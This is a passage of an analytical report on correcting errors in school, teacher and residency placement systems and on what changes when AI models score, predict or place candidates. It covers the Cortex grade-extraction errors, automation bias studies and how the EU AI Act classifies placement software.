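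| First choice | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| One of top five | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Random placement | 0.9% | 1.6% |

More pupils get their first choice when each pupil has one lottery number for all schools, but a bad number then hurts a pupil's chances at every school. Amsterdam therefore had to choose between disappointing more pupils slightly and fewer pupils badly.

OSVO first planned to return to the kind of lottery it used before 2015. The parents' group collected 1,200 signatures for a match with one lottery number per pupil, and the city adopted that in 2016. According to *Eerste analyse matching en loting vo Amsterdam 2016* (2016), 37 pupils got no place. That year, pupils with priority at a school could use it only if they listed that school first, so some of them still had a reason to misstate their preferences.

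### Catching errors before results are final

Ada loses the Rome post in a re-run only because the correction comes after the match. If Carla had seen her position on Rome's list before the match, an official could have corrected it before Ada got the post. An authority can allow this by setting a correction window, a period in which candidates check their data and the authority can still change the result.

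There are good reasons to have one window for corrections before the match and another after provisional results. Before the match, nobody has a place to lose, but candidates don't know which errors matter and may not check for them. Afterwards, Carla has a strong reason to check Rome's list, but Ada has an equally strong reason to keep quiet about a mistake that helped her. If the authority has told everyone that the results are provisional, Ada at least knows not to sign a lease yet.

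Preference lists should stay closed during the second window, because candidates could otherwise change them to suit the provisional cutoffs. The authority should also collect all the corrections and re-run the match once. If it settled complaints one by one, it could give one candidate a post that belongs to another.

It is hard to say how many errors such windows would catch, because most of the figures come from appeals made after the results and include appeals on grounds other than error. In England, the 9.7 percent success rate for infant class appeals is probably closer to an error rate than the overall figures, since panels have less freedom to admit a child to these classes for other reasons. But that rate covers only families who appealed. Success rates for secondary schools ranged from zero in some areas to 39 out of 41 in Sunderland, and schools' error rates are unlikely to differ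 that much. In New York in 2003/04, about 5,100 of 90,000 applicants appealed and roughly half won, so fewer than 3 percent of all applicants got a change this way.

Amsterdam's parents reported that about 50 children, less than 1 percent of those in the 2015 match, were not properly entered in the pupil registration system. Each error could also have changed where other pupils were placed.

Candidates will miss some errors even if they have time to look. In the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, participants filed many appeals that could not succeed, and did not file about three in ten of those that were certain to succeed and would have left them better off. An authority should therefore check a sample of files itself during the window, particularly those of candidates near a cutoff. Bruno has nothing to report in either window, so he depends on Carla or an official noticing the mistake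 in Rome's list.

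## What changes when an AI model ranks or places people?

An official can find the mistake in Rome's list because a written rule determines where Ada and Carla should be ranked. If a machine-learning model had ranked them, the official could still check that the model had received the right files, but would have no written rule to check the order against.

Authorities could use AI in three ways, and each leaves a candidate with something different to check:

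| Use | What makes the placement | What a candidate can check |
|---|---|---|
| A model scores each file | A fixed matching rule that uses the scores | Whether someone with a lower score has the post she wanted |
| A model predicts how well each person would do in each post | A program that looks for the best total | Whether the facts about her are right |
| A language-model agent handles the case | The agent, following written instructions | Whether the result contradicts the instructions |

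The bodies that run the Italian, French, British and American matches all describe fixed rules for placing people. In American medicine, though, hospitals already use AI earlier in the process to help them read applications.

### Wrong grades in American residency applications

Doctors apply for American residencies through ERAS, a service run by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). The AAMC says that ERAS itself does not use AI to analyse, sort or evaluate applications. But from July 2025 the AAMC gave every residency program free access to Cortex, a review tool made by the company Thalamus.

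Cortex uses text-recognition software to read grades from medical school transcripts and shows how they compare with other students' grades. This is useful because schools use more than 40 grading scales, and some give "honors" to 5 percent of students and others to 99.9 percent. Thalamus has also described using a large language model to standardise course names and grade distributions.

Early in the 2025 season, people noticed that some of the grades on screen were wrong. Thalamus' *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025) acknowledged a small number of reports. It said that programs could not filter or reject applicants by these grades, and that the official transcripts were intact and available in the same tool. Ten days later, Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) attributed the errors to poor-quality or badly aligned documents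 and denied that they were an "AI hallucination".

The company ran the affected transcripts through three versions of ChatGPT, compared the answers, and extracted grades from a second document in each application. It tested the results against about 20,000 grades and reported that Cortex was now more than 99.3 percent accurate. It did not report Cortex's accuracy before these corrections.

An error rate of 0.7 percent would mean 140 wrong grades in 20,000. If errors were independent, an applicant with seven grades would have nearly a 5 percent chance of at least one mistake. But errors probably cluster in badly scanned transcripts, so fewer applicants would have any wrong grades, but some would have several.

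Thalamus was reassured that only ten of more than 4,000 customer inquiries reported wrong grades. This is weak evidence that the grades were accurate, because applicants could not see what Cortex displayed about them. The company had also decided against emailing all applicants, to avoid "unnecessary panic". It later apologised to those who would have liked to know, and promised a portal where applicants could check their extracted grades from July 2026. The portal is the most useful thing the company offered, because it would in effect give applicants a window to correct the model's output.

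Thalamus also said there was no current evidence that the errors had affected anyone's interviews. By mid-October about 10 percent of programs had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants. An applicant who didn't get an interview could not easily ask those programs what they had seen and whether it mattered.

### Predicting where people will do well

The best-known trials of predictive placement have involved refugees. Bansak and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, used past records to predict how likely each refugee was to find work in each place. They estimated that assigning people by these predictions would have raised employment by roughly 40 to 70 percent over existing practice in the United States and Switzerland. A ministry could use the same method for teachers or doctors.

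Suppose a model predicts how well Ada and Carla would do in two posts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Rome | Milan |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80 | 70 |
| Carla | 75 | 50 |

Both women want Rome. If Ada goes there and Carla goes to Milan, the total is 130. Swapping them raises it to 145, so the program assigns Ada to Milan and Carla to Rome. It does this even though the model predicts that Ada would do better in Rome than Carla would.

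Deferred acceptance with these numbers as priorities would give Ada the post in Rome, so by that standard the program's placement leaves her with justified envy. Under the program's own rule she has no grounds for complaint, because the program followed it. Her placement depends on the prediction for Carla in Milan. If that had been above 65, Ada would have got Rome.

Ada could be right about everything in her own file and still need to dispute the model's number for Carla in Milan, a city neither of them wants. Nobody will find out whether that number was right, because Carla isn't going there. The ministry can test the model's average accuracy on people it has placed, but that would not settle Ada's case.

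This may still be a good way to place refugees, who often have no strong preference between towns they have never seen. It is much harder to defend for teachers, who have preferences and, in Italy, a legal claim to have their priorities respected.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent could read a doctor's letter about an applicant's sick child, check it against the rules on special circumstances and choose a post for the applicant. It could consider facts that don't fit any box on a form and, in principle, claims that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

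Less evidence exists about agents in this role than about grade extraction. Leonardo Parona answered for the EU in the comparative study that includes Zußner's answer for Austria. He found no documented case of the EU using even a simple algorithm, like Caius's for assigning teachers, to recruit its own staff, but this finding doesn't cover national or local authorities. Italy's 2025 AI law would stop a public body from letting an agent make the decision itself.

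An agent that handles one case at a time, like an official who has only Ada's file, can judge whether her reasons are good but can't tell who else would move if she got Rome. The sensible use would be to have the agent assess her claim and let a matching rule decide the placement.

### No correct score to compare with

Scoring seems the safest of the three uses because the familiar matching rule still places people. Suppose Ada wants a post in Rome, but a model scores her 71 and Carla 74, and Carla gets it. If Carla had scored 68 and still got the post, Ada could have shown that it went to someone with lower priority, just as she could before.

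But suppose Ada's real complaint is that she has twelve years' experience and Carla has eight. If a rule gave points for seniority, an official could add up the years and find the mistake. With the learned score, Carla has higher priority because the model scored her higher. Ada would have to show that the score of 71 is wrong, and no written calculation gives the correct one.

She can still argue that the model wrongly counted her experience as two years, or used her age or health unlawfully. She can also argue that it predicts badly for people like her, though that would show up only across many candidates, or that the ministry had no power to replace seniority with a prediction. But she can't prove an ordinary misranking from two people's files.

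The school district in Houston, Texas, used a private company's statistical model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The model estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The district would not correct an individual teacher's score after the analysis was complete. Doing so would have meant paying to run the whole analysis again, and other teachers' scores might have changed. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores, and the district settled.

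In a matching system with fixed points, other candidates can affect a person's placement but not their score. If a model is trained on all the candidates, each person's score can also depend on the other candidates' files. Correcting Bruno's file might then change Ada's score as well as her placement.

### Will the model give the same answer again?

Primerano distinguishes deterministic algorithms, in which an input allows only one next step, from probabilistic ones, in which several are possible. Deferred acceptance is deterministic once any lottery numbers have been drawn. Many trained scoring models are also deterministic, provided the authority keeps the exact model and inputs.

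Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a supplier may withdraw or update a version at any time. Suppose an authority runs Ada's case through an agent 100 times, and the agent recommends Rome 60 times and Milan 40 times. Ada could learn very little from a single re-run, but from all 100 she can see that the original result was close to a coin toss, which is a good argument for having a person decide.

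Repeating the run would not always expose an error, though. If an agent misreads a badly scanned letter the same way every time, it will give the same wrong answer 100 times.

### Which safeguards still work?

**Freezing the model** for each round is necessary for any re-run and ensures that the same version scores everyone. Thalamus improved its extraction during the season, so some programs may have looked at wrong grades before others saw the corrected ones. But freezing a model also preserves its faults. If the authority finds a fault, it should correct it, score everyone again and keep both versions.

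A log of the inputs is most useful when it includes both the original document and what the model extracted from it. A program director could correct a grade in Cortex because the transcript was still there. An agent's log would also need its instructions, any documents it looked up and any actions it took. The agent's written explanation is worth keeping too, though it may not describe what actually produced the answer.

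**Counterfactual explanations** describe what would have changed a candidate's result. For a fixed rule, the explanation is often just the cutoff. For a learned score, the authority has to change something in the candidate's file and rerun the frozen model. The authority might then tell Ada that two more years of service would have placed her in Rome.

That could be true and still be misleading, because another change, such as a degree from a different university, might have raised her score just as much. An authority would naturally mention the years of service instead. It would be better to let Ada choose a few changes herself, so she could test whether something irrelevant had counted against her. With predictive placement, she would also need to know what changes in other people's predictions would have changed her placement, which raises the usual privacy problem.

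Candidates keep a good deal of protection if the model only produces scores and a separate matching procedure makes the placements. They can compare their scores with the cutoffs, auditors can re-run the match, and people can dispute the model without disputing the whole procedure. But this arrangement can make the system look easier to check than it is, because every placement might follow correctly from scores that nobody can justify.

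An authority could limit the model further, to extracting facts. The model would read Ada's certificates and record twelve years of service, Ada would confirm the number, and a published ranking rule would turn it into points. If the model read "12" as "2", she would spot the error. The authority would lose whatever a learned score might add in predicting good teachers, but for most public posts the tradeoff seems worthwhile.

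### How well do people catch a model's errors?

Thalamus reported that in every case it investigated, the faculty reviewing the application had identified the right grade from the official documents. But it mostly learned of errors that someone had noticed. A reviewer who believed a wrong grade would have had no reason to contact the company, so we can't tell from these cases how many errors reviewers missed.

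Directors also had a reason not to check grades closely. The AAMC advertises that Cortex cuts screening time by an average of 50 percent, while Thalamus urges reviewers to verify the information against the official transcript. Checking every grade would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Experiments in medicine suggest that people can miss many of the errors in an AI system's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

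De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reported a more encouraging result in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They studied staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania while a technical fault was producing some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the system could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, which probably helped them notice the errors.

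Neither study concerned placements, but both are relevant to how an authority should arrange a review. An official can check an extracted grade against a transcript, but she can check a suitability score of 71 only against her own impression of the file, which may well change once she has seen the score. She should therefore assess the file first. The authority should also slip some files with known errors into her work, because otherwise it can't know how many she catches.

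A reviewer could not check the predictive placement in the example using Ada's file alone. The reviewer would also need Carla's predictions, and with 100,000 teachers would need a computer.

### Is a matching program an AI system?

The EU's AI Act gives people extra protection against some uses of AI in education and employment. The Act applies only to AI systems, so the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) makes being an AI system the first condition for high-risk status.

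Under the Act, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A recital, part of the Act's introductory explanation, excludes software based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Deferred acceptance seems clearly excluded, because people wrote every step and can work through a small case by hand.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) mostly support this. They exclude programs that follow "fixed human-programmed rules", ordinary spreadsheets, and even a chess program that evaluates moves by a fixed method. They also treat many years of use as a sign that software does only basic data processing. On this reading, Italy's transfer program and the spreadsheet that French courses use both fall outside the Act.

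But the same guidelines list "sorting, searching, matching" among the operations that AI systems based on encoded knowledge may use, along with "search and optimisation methods". A lawyer could argue that this covers a matching program, but the argument would rely heavily on one word, and "matching" in an expert system usually means comparing facts with the conditions of a rule. The argument is stronger for a program that searches millions of possible placements for the best total.

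An amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds a little support by including "search and optimisation" in a list of AI technologies. However, the list is used to determine which bodies are competent to assess which systems, and it doesn't change the Act's definition.

The Commission's later examples make it less clear which systems count as AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a municipal system that assigns pupils by home address, catchment area, capacity and siblings as high-risk. Gothenburg's program did much the same thing with fixed rules. The draft also discusses an "AI-enabled grade calculator" that works out a weighted average, which any spreadsheet can do. The Commission presumably means systems that already meet the definition of AI, but it doesn't explain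 how a program that calculates a weighted average would meet it.

Parona takes a similar shortcut when he classes Caius's algorithm as high-risk, although it is only a serial dictatorship.

Lawyers and campaigners have both complained about the Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic in the draft version's examples. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objects in particular to the treatment of logistic regression, a statistical method that uses past cases to estimate how likely something is. The Commission mentions it among established methods that fall outside the definition, but ICCL argues that the Act covers it when authorities use it to make decisions about people.

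Austria's public employment service had a model that used logistic regression to sort jobseekers by their chance of finding work, but the data protection authority stopped its planned launch in 2020. A jobseeker placed in the bottom group would have had good reason to want an explanation, even though logistic regression is an old statistical method.

ICCL has the better argument, because the recital excludes rules that people alone defined. In a regression, people choose the method and the data, but the data determine the weights. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, the Act probably doesn't cover a fixed matching program, it does cover a complex machine-learning score, and it may or may not cover a simple regression or an optimiser.

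### When is a placement system high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including AI systems that determine admission or "assign" people to education at any level, and systems for recruiting or selecting workers. A model that scored substitute teachers would fall under recruitment. One that moved permanent teachers would probably fall under another entry, for decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship. The Commission describes such terms as those without which one side might not have agreed to the job, which would surely include a requirement to work 800 kilometres from home.

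AI that places doctors in training might fall under either education or recruitment. The Commission treats AI that selects apprentices for a firm as recruitment, because the apprentice is also getting a job. A trainee doctor is in much the same position.

A system stays on the list even if a human reviews its output, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions generally cover only decisions made without real human involvement. The provider, meaning the company or body that develops the system, can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves something a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. A system that profiles people, which broadly means automatically evaluating personal aspects of them, cannot be exempt.

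The Commission would normally exempt a tool that extracts information from transcripts and puts it into a usable format. The trouble in the American season shows that this is risky, because even a tool that only reads grades can misread them and cause an applicant to miss out on an interview.

The draft partly answers this. It exempts a preparatory function only if the function is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence the decision. Extracting data for a searchable archive would therefore be exempt, but extracting the numbers used in a ranking arguably would not. Cortex would be a hard case if used in Europe, because it also displays percentiles but does not use them in any scoring.

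The Commission also says that an authority cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into several AI components. It would assess the components together, including agents that work through linked actions. If a trained model's score feeds a fixed matching rule, the model is high-risk by itself because it evaluates candidates.

### Duties and explanations

Article 26 of the Act sets out duties for deployers, the bodies that use a high-risk system. A ministry would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell candidates that it was using the system in decisions about them. It would also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months is far too short for a placement dispute, since the teacher in Bari sued in 2021 over a transfer round from 2016. An authority should keep its logs at least until the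 time limit for claims has passed.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. This assessment might reveal a ranking rule that disadvantages disabled teachers, but could hardly reveal the clerk's error in Bruno's file.

Under Article 86, a rejected candidate can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this applies even when a human is involved in the decision, and that the ministry cannot send her to its supplier for an answer.

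The right is to an explanation, not a correction. In the predictive example, an honest explanation would have to include the fact that the total was higher with Carla in Rome. It is unclear whether Ada could also demand the predictions behind that total, and without them she could not check whether the explanation was true.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the new date to depend on whether the standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

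| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and most of the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from the parts with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | The classification of Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties of providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

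Article 86 is not in the chapter that the amendment delayed, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in that chapter, so there may be no high-risk system for Article 86 to apply to until December 2027. A court could decide that Article 86 already applies because Annex III already lists the systems, but a candidate in the 2027 rounds would be safer relying on the GDPR and national law.

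She may have to wait longer if the system is already in use. A ministry that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design has until August 2030 to comply. This gives authorities a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when changing it would make it fairer.

The classification guidelines are also still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

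### What a fixed program escapes

If a matching program is not an AI system, the Act does not require the authority to keep logs, assess the effect on fundamental rights, tell candidates about the program or explain its role. These duties would probably not have applied to the Gothenburg program, which measured distances in a straight line across the river. Other law still applies, including the GDPR and, in Italy, the requirements of knowability and non-exclusivity.

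Some of the missing protection matters less when a fixed rule places people, because a candidate who has the rule and the right data can work out what should have happened without an explanation of how a model weighed her file. But she needs the logs just as much as a candidate ranked by a model, as Gothenburg's repeated re-runs showed.

The distinction between fixed and learned rules gives authorities a reason to prefer fixed ones, which is fine if the rules are public. It also gives them a reason to disguise learned rules as fixed ones. A ministry could fit a regression to its past appointments, round the weights to whole numbers and publish them as a table of points. Candidates could then check their scores by hand, but they would still be entitled to ask why a postgraduate degree was worth seven points. Replying that the number came from past data would not be an adequate answer.
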